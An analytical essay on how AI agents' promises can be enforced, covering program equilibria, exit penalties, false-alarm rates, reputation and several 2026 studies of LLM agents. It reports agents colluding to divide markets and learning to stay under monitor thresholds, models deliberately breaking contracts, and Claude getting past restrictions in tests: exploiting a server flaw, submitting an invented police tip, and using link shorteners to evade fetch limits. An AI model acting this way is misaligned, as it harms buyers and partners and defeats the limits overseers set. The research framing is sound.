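In 2004, Tennenholtz described a way for agents to bind themselves without a third party choosing their moves. Each player submits a program that chooses that player's move, and each program can read the other's text. One such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 2. If only one does, the program defects and the other player gets at most 1. Both players submitting it is therefore a program equilibrium, which supports cooperation in a single round between players who care only about their own payoffs.

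The rule is brittle, since one extra space in either program's text leads to mutual defection. Caspar Oesterheld later proposed a program that cooperates with a small probability, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. Two such programs cooperate even if their code is written differently.

Agents built on language models fit this theory badly. A2A hides each agent's workings, and even someone with B's full weights could not determine from them what B will do. B's operator could, however, publish just the short piece of ordinary code that checks B's running total before each purchase. A could read this code but would still need proof that every purchase goes through it.

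### A price for leaving

So far the aim has been to make B perform, but sometimes A and B earn more in total if B doesn't. Suppose that before A has handed over any money, another customer offers B a job for the same hours that is worth 5 to B. If B stays, A and B earn 2 each, for a total of 4. If B leaves, B earns 5 and A earns 1, the same as if A had never dealt with B, for a total of 6.

Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser proposed contracts that let either software agent withdraw by paying a price agreed in advance. If the price is 1, which is what A loses when B withdraws, B pays it and keeps 4, which is 2 more than B would have had from doing the job. A ends up with 2, the same as if B had done the job.

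The price of leaving has to equal A's loss, which is 1, so that B leaves exactly when leaving raises the total. B leaves whenever the other offer is worth more to it than 2 plus the price, and leaving raises the total only if the offer is worth more than 3.

| Price of leaving | B leaves for offers above | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.2 | B leaves for offers between 2.2 and 3, and the total falls |
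| 1 | 3 | Nothing |
| 4 | 6 | B turns down offers between 3 and 6 that would have raised the total |

Economists call a breach of this kind efficient. Overspending in the standard example is inefficient because B gains 1 and A loses 2. B would never choose to overspend if it had to compensate A for the full loss. Requiring full compensation therefore deters inefficient breaches while still allowing efficient ones, provided that someone can measure A's loss, which A has a reason to exaggerate.

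Sandholm and Lesser also noticed that if both agents want to leave a contract, each may wait in the hope that the other will leave first and pay. They found that contracts that let either side pay to leave can still benefit both, and can make some deals possible that neither side would accept if it had to commit fully.

*Reasoning About Commitments and Penalties for Coordination Between Autonomous Agents* (Excelente-Toledo, Bourne and Jennings, 2001) went further by letting agents adjust these terms as circumstances change. In a simulated grid world, agents could choose total, partial or loose commitment, with three kinds of sanction for dropping out. This suits agents that constantly receive new offers. A strict commitment is worth more to a partner that has already made plans around it than to one that could easily find a replacement.

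### A written ban against monitored fines

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, January 2026) compares how language models respond to rules with and without penalties. In the experiment, pairs of agents ran competing firms that sold the same two products. Each round, each firm chose how much of each product to make, and more output meant lower prices. If the firms quietly specialize in different products, both face less competition and buyers pay more. Enforcement here protects outsiders (the buyers) from cooperation between the two agents.

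The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in same-model and mixed pairs. There were three groups of 90 runs each. The first had no rule against collusion. In the second, the prompt included a fixed text that forbade collusion and dividing the market. In the third, a simple program checked for signs of market division and triggered warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspension. The researchers graded collusion from 0 to 4 by how far the market had departed from ordinary competition.

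| | No rule | Written ban | Monitored sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion (grade 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average grade, all pairs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average grade, two Grok-4 Fast agents | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Average grade, two GPT-5 Mini agents | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |

The written ban did not reliably reduce collusion. It seems to have helped with Grok, but GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with the ban than without it. Sanctions reduced collusion in all six combinations of models.

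Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the result with the penalty condition given above. That explanation fits only loosely, because a penalty that deterred perfectly would seldom be used. At least one warning or sanction occurred in 81 of the 90 runs, and the monitor imposed 427 fines, nearly five per run. It looks more as though the agents began to collude and changed course after a warning or a fine.

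The fines may not be the only cause of the improvement either. In every round, agents in the third group also received a notice with their current status, the penalties they faced and advice on how to recover. Agents in the second group received the same fixed text each time and no feedback on whether their conduct counted as collusion. A group that received notices but no fines would have separated the two effects. The monitor also used the same kinds of measures that the researchers used to grade the outcome, so agents may have learned to stay under its thresholds. The researchers acknowledge that fixed thresholds encourage this. Still, the drop from 45 severe runs to 5 is large, and far greater than any reduction from a static rule in the prompt.

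### Restrictions that an agent can get around

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what can happen when a restriction covers less than its designers intended. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that one of the forms was a police tip that Claude had invented.

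Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. The company still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, a much blunter form of prevention than before.

In these cases, nothing seems to have stopped Claude from submitting the form, but the fee, the token and the limits in the fetch tool were real barriers, and Claude found a way past them. A spending limit can also be bypassed. If A's card declines any single charge above $500, B can make two charges of $350. To prevent this, the limit has to apply to B's total spending across every card and account it can reach. Cutting off the web closes all such routes at once, but the evaluations then can't show how the model behaves on live websites.

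None of this involved promises between agents with different operators. Anthropic could also inspect its own model's activity, while A can't inspect B's. If a developer finds it hard to anticipate ways around its own restrictions, A should be cautious about relying on a limit that B's operator has described but not demonstrated.

### Contracts that agents negotiate themselves

In the examples so far, the terms are given. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues let agents write their own in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (July 2026). In their test, CT-Bench, two agents cross a board of sixteen squares. An agent uses up a chip of the matching colour each time it enters a coloured square. One agent starts with red chips and the other with blue. An agent that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and an agent that doesn't scores nothing. On many boards,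 at least one agent needs the other's chips.

In the main version, agents could promise to pay for each other's later moves and then refuse when payment was due. Across six models, they failed to pay 32% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 1% of the time, GPT-4.1 23%, and Qwen3-30B 94%. Agents sometimes failed to pay because they had run out of chips, so these figures don't count only deliberate refusals.

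Wyse and colleagues then let the agents negotiate a contract before the game. They tried three kinds.

- In a coded trading contract, the agents agree on which squares each will pay for. The chip moves automatically, and an agent that has no chip left to give scores 0 for the game. This combines prevention with a penalty.
- In a natural-language contract, nobody turns the agreement into code. A separate language model, Qwen3-235B, rereads the whole negotiation at each turn and decides whether the agreement covers the move.
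- In a points contract, the agents agree to hand over up to 20 points if one of them reaches the goal. This works like the payment contract in the prisoner's dilemma, and code carries it out at the end.

With coded trading contracts, the agents' joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each agent needed the other, both reached the goal 79% of the time with a contract and 61% without one.

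Natural-language contracts did worse than no contract on those boards, at 46%. They covered about as many squares as the coded contracts, but neither kind covered quite enough to finish, so the agents still had to trade along the way. Agents with natural-language contracts proposed and accepted only about half as many trades. When they turned down a trade, they cited their contract as the reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% under coded contracts. They seem to have treated a partial agreement as complete and stopped looking for gaps, although an agreement that is open to interpretation might be expected to handle gaps better.

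Contracts also divided the gains unevenly. On boards where one agent could finish alone and the other couldn't, coded trading contracts raised the weaker agent's score by 68% but didn't significantly change the stronger agent's. A stronger agent that looked after its operator's interests would have asked for something in return. Points contracts on these boards often favored the stronger agent instead, and in 39% of cases only one side was to receive anything.

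The study is small. Each model played only against a copy of itself, mostly once per board, and no reputation carried over between games. The models were well behind the best available in July 2026, and better ones might negotiate more complete contracts. Breaking fewer promises did not guarantee a higher joint score. Without contracts, Llama 4 Scout broke 53% of its promises and reached 84% of the maximum joint score, while GPT-4.1 broke 23% and reached 72%.

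### What enforcement cannot reach

The board in CT-Bench is fixed, so agents could in principle foresee everything that mattered, but most contracts leave something out. If B's supplier goes bankrupt halfway through a job for A, their contract may not cover it, and code will still carry out the original terms. A court can consider what the parties would reasonably have wanted, but that takes time and the ruling is hard to predict.

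Some promises also concern facts that nobody can check from outside. Code can add up charges and compare them with $500, but it can't easily tell whether B looked hard for a good price. Even if A and B both know that B didn't, A may have no way to prove it to a judge. In the penalty condition, such promises have a β close to zero. If only one lapse in twenty can be proved, the penalty has to be twenty times the gain, and few operators would accept that.

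The penalty also can't exceed what B's operator owns. If the operator has assets of 0.5, no court can take 1.18 from it, and the promise fails even if every breach is detected. An operator might arrange this on purpose by setting up a separate company with an empty bank account for each agent. A bond solves the problem because the money is set aside before the job starts, and a spending cap avoids it.

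Finally, someone has to make sure that the enforcer does its job. In an example from Yan and colleagues, one agent, Alice, misses a deadline and owes a fine. Another agent, Bob, has two seconds to collect it, and if he fails, a further rule removes him from the system. Something must then enforce that rule too. Since every added enforcer would itself need checking, the agents at some point have to rely on one for other reasons, such as its having little to gain from cheating. A platform that takes a commission on an agent's purchases would be a poor choice to police that agent's spending.

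### Whether penalties and law fit AI agents

People have traditionally used incentives, monitoring and enforcement to control those who act for them. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) finds a problem with each and doubts that they will work well on AI agents. An AI agent doesn't necessarily care about money or freedom, so fines and prison may not deter it. Making it care could backfire, because an agent that valued its own wealth would have a conflict of interest with its user, and one that valued its freedom might resist being shut down. Many failures also come from a lack of competence, which incentives won't fix.

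Monitoring is hard because agents act faster and on a larger scale than people can follow. Other AI systems could monitor them, but those systems can have the same faults, and people may trust them too much. Monitoring only identifies a problem, so something else has to stop it or punish the agent responsible. Switching the agent off is one way to do this, but it may be very costly if a business depends on that agent.

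Kolt is mostly concerned with people controlling their own agents. Between A and B, the penalty can fall on B's operator, just as a loss of reputation can. Kolt acknowledges something similar, citing an argument that AI developers may be highly sensitive to their reputations and could train agents to take account of this. The market experiment also suggests that fines can influence an agent even if it doesn't care about money in any deep sense. The agent was instructed to pursue profit, and it changed its behaviour when fines reduced that profit.

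The point about competence is harder to answer. If B overspends because it misreads currencies, a fine gives its operator a reason to fix B but does nothing for A in the meantime. Prevention works better here. Developers can also make software keep detailed records of everything it does, an advantage over human agents that Kolt also notes. If A or a court can see those records, β could be higher for an AI agent than for a person.

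All of this assumes that B's agreements bind its operator. Kolt notes that under the common law of agency, as summarised in the standard American text, an agent must be a person or an organisation with legal capacity. B is neither, so it can't owe A damages itself, but its operator can still be bound. The law treats the software more like a tool than an employee, and under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms.

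Courts have been unsympathetic to operators that disown their software. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia awarded about C$650 in damages to a passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed about refunds, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case is only weak guidance for A and B, because it was a small claim about misleading information and did not involve a contract between two agents.

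The law on mistakes is less settled. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered trades that programs had made in cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The platform had cancelled the trades, arguing that they rested on an obvious mistake. The court looked at what the programmer had known and intended when writing the software, found no knowledge of a mistake, and held the platform liable for breach of contract. This approach suits programs that always do the same thing in the same situation. If B is a language model and agrees to an absurd price, perhaps no programmer ever thought about that price, and it is unclear whose knowledge a court should examine.

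## Telling honest error from deliberate defection

A court can question a programmer to find out why a program accepted an absurd price, but A usually has only a $700 bill to go on. The reason for the overspending should affect what A does next. If B's operator wanted the larger fee, B will probably overspend again whenever that looks safe. If B misread a currency, the overspending ends once somebody fixes the fault, and both sides lose good business if A keeps avoiding B after that.

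### Why agents break promises

B could end up spending $700 for at least five reasons.

| Cause | What happened | Kind of breach |
|---|---|---|
| B never meant it | B was already planning to spend $700 when it promised $500 | Deliberate defection |
| Change of mind | B meant to stay within $500, then found a dearer supplier and a larger fee | Deliberate defection |
| Lack of ability | B cannot add up charges from different suppliers | Honest error |
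| Misunderstanding | B took $500 to be the limit for each supplier | Honest error |
| Outside event | The supplier added a surcharge after B had placed the order | Honest error |

A breach is deliberate defection only if B could have kept its promise and chose not to, and it is honest error only if B was trying to keep it. Some breaches are neither. Suppose B planned to overspend, and the supplier then added a surcharge that would have pushed any order past the $500 limit. B could not have kept its promise, but it wasn't trying to either. A should treat B as a cheat, because B's plan to overspend predicts how it will act on the next job better than the surcharge does.

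The bill can be the same whether an agent lied from the start or changed its mind later. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) offers a way to distinguish the two cases by calling a claim dishonest if it conflicts with the model's own judgement at the time. B's promise is dishonest if B was already planning to overspend, but not if B decided to do so an hour later for the larger fee. The private plans that Shi and colleagues collected before each announcement show what the agent intended at that point. However, the definition covers only explicit claims, so B would not count as dishonest if it promised $500 and didn't mention a surcharge it knew was coming.

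The same penalty can deter both kinds of cheat, but A can also prevent some changes of mind by removing the temptation to defect later. For example, if B's operator earned a flat fee, it would gain nothing extra from a more expensive supplier.

### Careless promises and changed instructions

Some agents promise things without checking whether they can do them. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that promise a later action when nothing in their software could carry it out. For example, an assistant that only runs when the user writes to it might say "I'll remind you tomorrow". Anyone who checks the assistant's configuration can tell immediately that it can't send the reminder.

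The researchers gave models 293 requests of this kind in October 2026. Four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters (Gemma 4, Llama 3.1, Qwen3.5 and Ministral 3) had no tools and no information about what they could do after replying. They failed in 45.9% of responses, mostly by making empty promises and sometimes by claiming to have already set a reminder. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4%, although it also judged all the responses, including its own. The judging was somewhat harsh, but the open models still failed at least 31.5% of the time when the researchers resolved every disagreement with human annotators in the models' favour.

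The models had nothing to gain from these promises, so "deliberate defection" is the wrong label. But "honest error" understates the operator's responsibility. A short paragraph telling the open models what they could and couldn't do cut their failure rate to 25.0%, and any operator could have added it for free. An operator that leaves it out is careless, even if its agent didn't intend to deceive anyone.

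Making agents more careful can also lead them to decline requests they could fulfil. A stricter prompt, which told models to use the right tool or admit that they couldn't help, removed most of the failures when they had no tools. When they had a scheduler, the same approach raised the share of feasible requests they declined by 8.8 percentage points. An operator that punished every empty promise might likewise get an agent that is too reluctant to commit.

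Classifying a breach requires looking at the operator's conduct as well as the agent's, because an operator can change an agent's instructions after it has made a promise. Suppose B promises in the morning to stay within $500, and at noon its operator rewrites its prompt to allow $700. B then follows the new instructions and breaks the promise, perhaps with no memory of it. B has not lied or changed its mind, but the operator could have left the prompt alone and stood to gain from changing it, so A should treat this as deliberate defection by the operator. If the operator had only cleared B's memory to save money, it would have been careless. If a model provider's update had changed B's behaviour overnight, the breach would be closer to an outside event, though testing might have caught the change.

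### When A sees only the outcome

Often A can't find out any of this. Suppose A never deals with B again after observing a breach. Then the detection rate β matters, and so does the false-alarm rate ε, which is the chance that A observes a breach even though B was trying to keep its promise, because B made a mistake or A misread the evidence.

Let *L* be the value today of the business that B loses through exclusion. If B tries to keep its promise, it earns 2 and loses *L* with probability ε. If it cheats, it earns 3 and loses *L* with probability β. Keeping the promise pays if 2 − ε*L* is at least 3 − β*L*, which gives

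(β − ε)*L* ≥ 1

Exclusion costs B 1 in each later round. But even an honest B might not have reached those rounds, since a false alarm could have ended the business first. The loss is therefore

*L* = δ + δ²(1 − ε) + δ³(1 − ε)² + … = δ/(1 − δ(1 − ε))

At δ = 0.8 and ε = 0.05, *L* is 0.8/0.24, or 3.33. With β at 0.85, the left side of the condition is 0.80 × 3.33 = 2.67, so the promise holds comfortably. At ε = 0.35, *L* is 0.8/0.48, or 1.67, and the left side is 0.50 × 1.67 = 0.83, so the promise fails even though A still catches 85% of real breaches.

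| False-alarm rate ε | *L* | (β − ε)*L* | Average rounds before A wrongly excludes an honest B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 3.40 | Never |
| 0.05 | 3.33 | 2.67 | 20 |
| 0.20 | 2.22 | 1.44 | 5 |
| 0.30 | 1.82 | 1.00 | 3.3 |
| 0.35 | 1.67 | 0.83 | 2.9 |

False alarms weaken the promise by narrowing the difference between what happens to an honest agent and what happens to a cheat, and by making future business worth less to an honest agent. Above ε = 0.30, B may as well take its 3 now because it will probably lose A's business soon anyway.

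A misses a worthwhile trade here only because it can't tell whether B tried or cheated. Even if every false alarm at ε = 0.35 were a real failure that left A with nothing, A would earn 2 × 0.65 = 1.3 on average from a B that tried its best, which is more than the 1 it gets by staying away.

### Punishing agents that A believes are honest

When ε is 0.05, B does best by keeping its promise, and A can work this out. So A should conclude that any breach it sees is almost certainly a false alarm. But if A forgave every breach, B would lose nothing by cheating and would start to cheat. So A has to exclude B even though it believes B was honest.

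Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analysed this problem in a cartel. Each firm agrees to hold back production to keep prices high, but firms see the market price and not what the others produce. A low price may mean that somebody cheated or that demand was weak. In their model, the firms start a price war of fixed length whenever the price falls below a set level. Nobody cheats in equilibrium, so weak demand causes every price war. The firms know this, but they still fight because cheating would be profitable if low prices didn't lead to price wars.

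A cartel harms its customers, but the same logic applies to useful promises. At ε = 0.05, the chance of wrongful exclusion lowers an honest B's total from 10 to 9.17. A may also be tempted to abandon the rule. After a false alarm, B can truthfully tell A that it was honest and that both would gain by carrying on. If B knows in advance that A will accept this argument, the threat of exclusion no longer deters B. Automating the rule might help A, since software can apply it regardless of appeals.

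### Forgiveness and its limits

A doesn't have to exclude B forever. If A returns after *T* rounds, the loss becomes

*L* = δ(1 − δ^*T*)/(1 − δ + εδ(1 − δ^*T*))

At ε = 0.05, excluding B for two rounds is enough to keep it honest, but one round is too short. With the two-round exclusion, an honest B's total rises from 9.17 to 9.66. A could also overlook some breaches at random and exclude B permanently for the rest.

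| False-alarm rate ε | Shortest exclusion that keeps B honest | Share of observed breaches A can overlook |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 rounds | 66% |
| 0.10 | 3 rounds | 61% |
| 0.20 | 4 rounds | 44% |
| 0.30 | Permanent | 0% |
| 0.35 | None is long enough | Not even 0% is strict enough |

So A can forgive least when false alarms are common, which is when honest agents need forgiveness most.

Forgiveness matters even more if both sides can retaliate, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The well-known tit-for-tat strategy starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. If two players use it and one defects by accident, they take turns punishing each other until another accident interrupts them. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compares three remedies. A generous player sometimes cooperates after the other has defected. A contrite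 player accepts retaliation for its own accidental defection without hitting back. A Pavlov player changes its move whenever its last payoff was low.

Generosity worked very well against players that had not adapted to noise. Contrition did even better against players that had, because it restored cooperation quickly. However, the accidents in this study were errors in carrying out a choice, so a player knew when it had done something it hadn't intended. If A misreads a correct bill, B doesn't know that it should be contrite. Generosity still works in that case, but a cheat can exploit it.

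In the $500 case, a contrite B might refund the $200. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models use apologies and compensation. Between August and October 2026, the researchers told pairs of agents how the last round of a prisoner's dilemma had gone, let each apologise, and then asked for the next move. Both agents in a pair ran on the same model. When told they had defected against a cooperator, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agents nearly always apologised and then cooperated, but their partners cooperated only 66% of the time for GPT-5.5 and 46% for Gemini. In a second experiment, agents could also offer compensation. Mutual cooperation followed when GPT-5.5 and Gemini agents compensated a partner they alone had defected against, but not when Claude Opus 4.8 and Mistral Large 3 agents did. Because the agents chose whether to offer compensation,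 we can't tell whether it caused the cooperation.

### Clauses, evidence and liability

A and B can also agree in advance on what excuses a breach. A contingency clause might let B spend up to $550 if the supplier raises its price halfway through the job. This lowers ε, because B no longer breaks its promise when that happens. But a cheat may falsely claim that the price went up, which lowers β. With permanent exclusion at δ = 0.8, the promise holds as long as β is at least 0.25 + 2ε. If a clause halves the false-alarm rate ε from 0.35 to 0.175, the promise holds unless false excuses push β below 0.60.

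Better evidence can also give B reason to keep its promise. Suppose two checkers examine each job independently, each with β = 0.85 and ε = 0.35, and A excludes B only if both report a breach. The combined detection rate is 0.85² = 0.72 and the combined false-alarm rate is 0.35² = 0.12. The left side of the condition rises from 0.83 to 1.61, so B keeps its promise. A misses more real breaches than before but wrongly excludes far fewer honest agents. The checkers' errors must be independent, though, and two copies of the same language model would probably misread the same bill in the same way. A second checker also doesn't help if B really did spend $700 by mistake, because A then needs evidence about the cause.

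A money penalty can work even when the evidence is too unreliable for exclusion to work. If B's operator pays *F* after each observed breach and business continues, the condition becomes (β − ε)*F* ≥ 1. At ε = 0.05, *F* must be at least 1.25, slightly more than the 1.18 needed without false alarms. At ε = 0.35, it must be at least 2. With *F* = 2, an honest B pays 0.70 a round on average and keeps 1.30, which is still better than having no business with A.

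Under this arrangement, called strict liability, the operator pays for every breach, whatever the cause. Contract law in common-law countries mostly works this way, with exceptions for events that make performance impossible. Strict liability gives the operator a reason to fix honest errors, and nobody has to find out what B intended. But it burdens honest operators in noisy markets, who will raise their fees or leave.

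Under a fault-based rule, the operator pays only if it cheated or was careless. This spares careful operators, but somebody has to investigate each breach, and cheats have a reason to make their breaches look like accidents. For software, carelessness may be easier to establish than intent. A court can ask whether B's operator tested how B handles currencies, or told B which tools it had, without deciding what B intended. A sensible compromise might be to charge the operator for the loss in every case and exclude agents only for cheating or repeated carelessness.

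### Why good reputations wear out

Imperfect evidence is also why a selfish agent's good reputation eventually wears out. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that this happens when honesty isn't the agent's best choice in a single round.

Bayes' rule shows why an agent with a good reputation is tempted to cheat. Suppose agent A observes a breach 5% of the time with an agent that always tries to keep its word and 85% of the time with one that always cheats. If A thinks there is a 50% chance that agent B is honest, one observed breach reduces this to about 6%. The same breach reduces a 99% chance only to 85%, and a 99.9% chance only to 98%. If A deals with B whenever the chance is above 50%, B can cheat once without losing A's business if its reputation is very good. If B cheats repeatedly, the breaches add up and A eventually learns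 that B is dishonest.

B can't avoid this in equilibrium by always being honest. In the simplest case, A's behaviour depends only on its estimate of B. If A expected even a selfish B to keep every promise, A would learn nothing from a bad bill about which kind of agent B was. A's estimate would stay the same, so B would lose nothing by cheating. If A could observe B's actions perfectly, the problem would disappear, because one breach would reveal B as selfish and end the relationship. A follow-up by Cripps and colleagues, *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships*, extends the result to cases where B can't tell what A thinks of it.

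This is consistent with the earlier result that a patient agent with some chance of being honest earns nearly as much as one known to be honest. That result concerns average earnings as seen from the start, whereas reputations wear out later. B may therefore treat its early customers better than its late ones.

Cripps and colleagues suggest that lasting reputations need a continuing source of doubt, such as the chance that an agent's type will change. AI agents provide plenty of doubt, since an operator can replace the model or sell the whole agent. If A becomes less certain about B after each update, the next bad bill will affect A's opinion more, and B has more reason to be careful. However, an honest agent also gets less credit for its past.

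### When partners disagree about who is honest

So far only A has judged B. In a larger market, agents also judge each other by how they treat third parties, so a mistake can spread. Under stern judging, for example, an agent loses its good standing by helping a partner in bad standing. Suppose C mistakenly believes that B cheated, while everyone else knows that B is honest. When A helps B, C sees A helping a cheat and marks A down. When D later helps A, C marks D down as well. Meanwhile, C refuses to help B, and everyone else marks C down for turning away an honest partner. Each of these disagreements can lead to more.

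In 2018 work cited by Lin and colleagues, Christian Hilbe and his co-authors found that most of the "leading eight" reputation rules stop being stable when each agent keeps its own opinions and sometimes misperceives what others do. The rules had seemed robust to errors because in earlier models everyone shared the same opinion, even when it was wrong.

A shared record would restore agreement, but it makes each false alarm more harmful, because B loses all its customers instead of only C. A shared record therefore needs better evidence than private opinions do, and some way to correct mistakes.

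### Breaches in simulated supply contracts

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on why language-model agents break agreements. In its simulation, ContractSim, a customer orders meals from a caterer over 11 weeks, and payment weeks alternate with production weeks. In some versions, ingredient prices change, food spoils and deliveries arrive short. Only the caterer sees these events, so a customer who receives too few meals can't tell bad luck from cheating. Nobody enforces the contract, and the two sides can't talk after signing it.

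Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol each played both roles under 180 contracts that the researchers generated. Their opponents were programs, including one that kept its side of the contract until the other side broke it. Against that program, the models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games. There were 4,860 games in total, including games between programs.

| Role and model | Games in which the model broke the contract first | Deliberate | Poor planning | Misread terms |
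|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 89.6% | 0% | 10.4% |
| Customer, Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | 96.3% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Customer, GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | 94.9% | 0% | 5.1% |
| Supplier, Claude Opus 5 | 41.7% | 89.3% | 9.3% | 1.3% |
| Supplier, Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16.1% | 27.6% | 65.5% | 6.9% |
| Supplier, GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.9% | 50.0% | 31.8% | 18.2% |

The last three columns divide the breaches by cause. On average across the models, 93.6% of customer breaches and 55.6% of supplier breaches were deliberate. The models differed widely as suppliers. Claude usually chose to break the contract, while Gemini usually ran out of ingredients or money. Because Gemini also broke far fewer contracts, the deliberate share rises to about two thirds when every classified supplier breach counts equally.

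A program designed to comply as profitably as possible still broke the contract in 2.8% of its games as a supplier. This is a useful estimate of how often bad luck causes a competent supplier to break the contract while trying to comply. The models' rates were roughly six to fifteen times as high. As a customer, the program never broke the contract first, since a customer only has to pay on schedule.

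The breach rate stayed about the same as the chance that a compliant supplier could fulfil the contract rose from 55% to 95%, and extra contingency clauses didn't lower it either. If breaches came mainly from difficulty, they should have become rarer as contracts got easier, so this result fits the high share of deliberate breaches. However, the comparison combines all three models, so it could hide an improvement in Gemini, whose supplier breaches were mostly failures of planning.

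The timing of the breaches also suggests that they were deliberate. GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the last payment once it had received all the food, as one would expect of a selfish player in a known last round. In one game, a Claude supplier delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its costs, then decided that losing them would cost less than continuing. It seems to have meant to keep its promise at first and later changed its mind.

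The setting also affected the models' behaviour. Sajja and colleagues turned one of the harder catering games into a contract for AI hosting, with the same rules but prices a thousand times as high. Averaged over both roles and all opponents, Claude's rate of breaking the contract first rose from 32% to 57%, and GPT's rose from 58% to 70%. The researchers describe the behaviour as broadly consistent across settings, but a difference this large would matter to a firm buying computing capacity.

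The researchers instructed the models only to maximise their own gain. When they added a sentence telling the models not to break the contract first, or warning that they could lose future contracts after a breach, the breach rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. The high rates therefore reflect what the models do for an operator who asks only for profit. The warning worked even though there were no future contracts to lose. Advice to plan ahead had no significant effect.

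Suppliers earned less when they were honest. With both added sentences, the models kept their contracts but did not manage them well, and as suppliers they earned much less than the compliant program. An operator that cares only about profit would have a reason to delete the sentences, and A would not see the change.

### What written reasoning reveals about intent

Claude Opus 5.5 labeled the causes of breaches in a single pass, based on the models' written reasoning and each game's record. It left out 63 of GPT's 162 customer breaches because they had no usable reasoning. The deliberate share of GPT's customer breaches could be anywhere from 58% to 97%, depending on how many of those 63 were deliberate.

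Reasoning that plainly weighs the gain from a breach is fairly strong evidence of intent. An innocent explanation is weaker evidence of honest error, because stated reasons don't always match behaviour. In the apology experiment, agents chose a reason from a fixed list, and many chose "repair trust" after learning that they had defected. Both sides cooperated in the next round about 74% of the time when Claude agents gave this reason, but only 23% of the time when Mistral agents did. In the Mistral case, both sides defected 49% of the time. Ufeoshi and colleagues treat this as a mismatch between words and actions and do not infer that the agents were insincere.

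A normally sees B's reasoning only if B's operator chooses to share it. If A forgave breaches that came with an innocent explanation, operators would have a reason to train their agents to write one, and the reasoning would become another form of cheap talk.

Patterns across many jobs are harder to fake. If B's currency mistakes were innocent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of ten in a row favouring B's operator would be 1 in 1,024. But some innocent faults always go one way, such as forgetting to include tax. A could also compare B's performance on equally hard jobs where B has different incentives to do well. If B does worse only when its operator gains from a poor result, the shortfall is probably deliberate, even if it looks like inability.

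These comparisons require many similar jobs, and A may have only one $700 bill. A platform that sees B's work for hundreds of customers is in a much better position to make the comparisons.

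## Whether enforcement replaces reputation or reinforces it

A platform that sees B's work for hundreds of customers can also hold deposits and collect fines. Its customers may then no longer need ratings, or the ratings may let the platform require smaller deposits. The deposits might also undo some of the ratings' benefits.

One position is that enforcement makes reputation unnecessary. For example, if agent A's payment card declines any charge above $500, A doesn't need to know how agent B treated its previous customers. A second is that the two combine, so that a deposit and a good reputation can together secure a promise that neither could secure alone. The third and most pessimistic is that enforcement damages informal trust, an effect economists call crowding out.

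The first position is right about the card, but enforcement replaces reputation only for the parts of a promise that it covers. The card stops B from overspending. B can still buy from the first supplier it finds, and A needs B's record to judge whether that is likely.

Enforcing part of a deal can also make reputation work better for the rest. *Order with Some Law* (Lazzarini, Miller and Zenger, 2004) reports an experiment that varied the cost of a contract and how likely people were to deal with each other again. Contracts that enforced some parts of a deal helped people keep the parts that no contract could cover, especially when they were unlikely to meet again. The experiment also tested whether contracts replace informal dealing, and the results favoured the view that they reinforce it.

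The standard example suggests a reason. Suppose B could gain 1 by skimping on its search for a good price and another 3 by overspending. With a detection rate of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, B loses 2.67 in expected later business if it cheats, which is too little to deter a gain of 4. Once A's card rules out overspending, B can gain only 1 by cheating, and the same expected loss is more than enough to deter it. If δ is 0.6 instead of 0.8, the expected loss falls to 1.12, which still deters skimping, but only because the card prevents overspending.

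### When neither is enough alone

Reputation and enforcement can also work on the same part of a promise. In the noisy version of the standard example (β = 0.85, ε = 0.35), permanent exclusion alone does not keep B honest, because (β − ε)*L* is only 0.83 and must be at least 1. A bond of 0.8 alone also fails, since 0.5 × 0.8 is 0.4.

Suppose A uses both, so that B's operator forfeits the bond *F* and B loses A's business after any observed breach. The condition becomes

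(β − ε)(*L* + *F*) ≥ 1

It would be a mistake to add 0.83 and 0.4 and conclude that there is something to spare. An honest B now forfeits the bond in 35% of rounds, at an average cost of 0.28. A round with A therefore brings it 1.72 instead of 2, and exclusion costs it 0.72 a round instead of 1. The value of the lost business falls accordingly:

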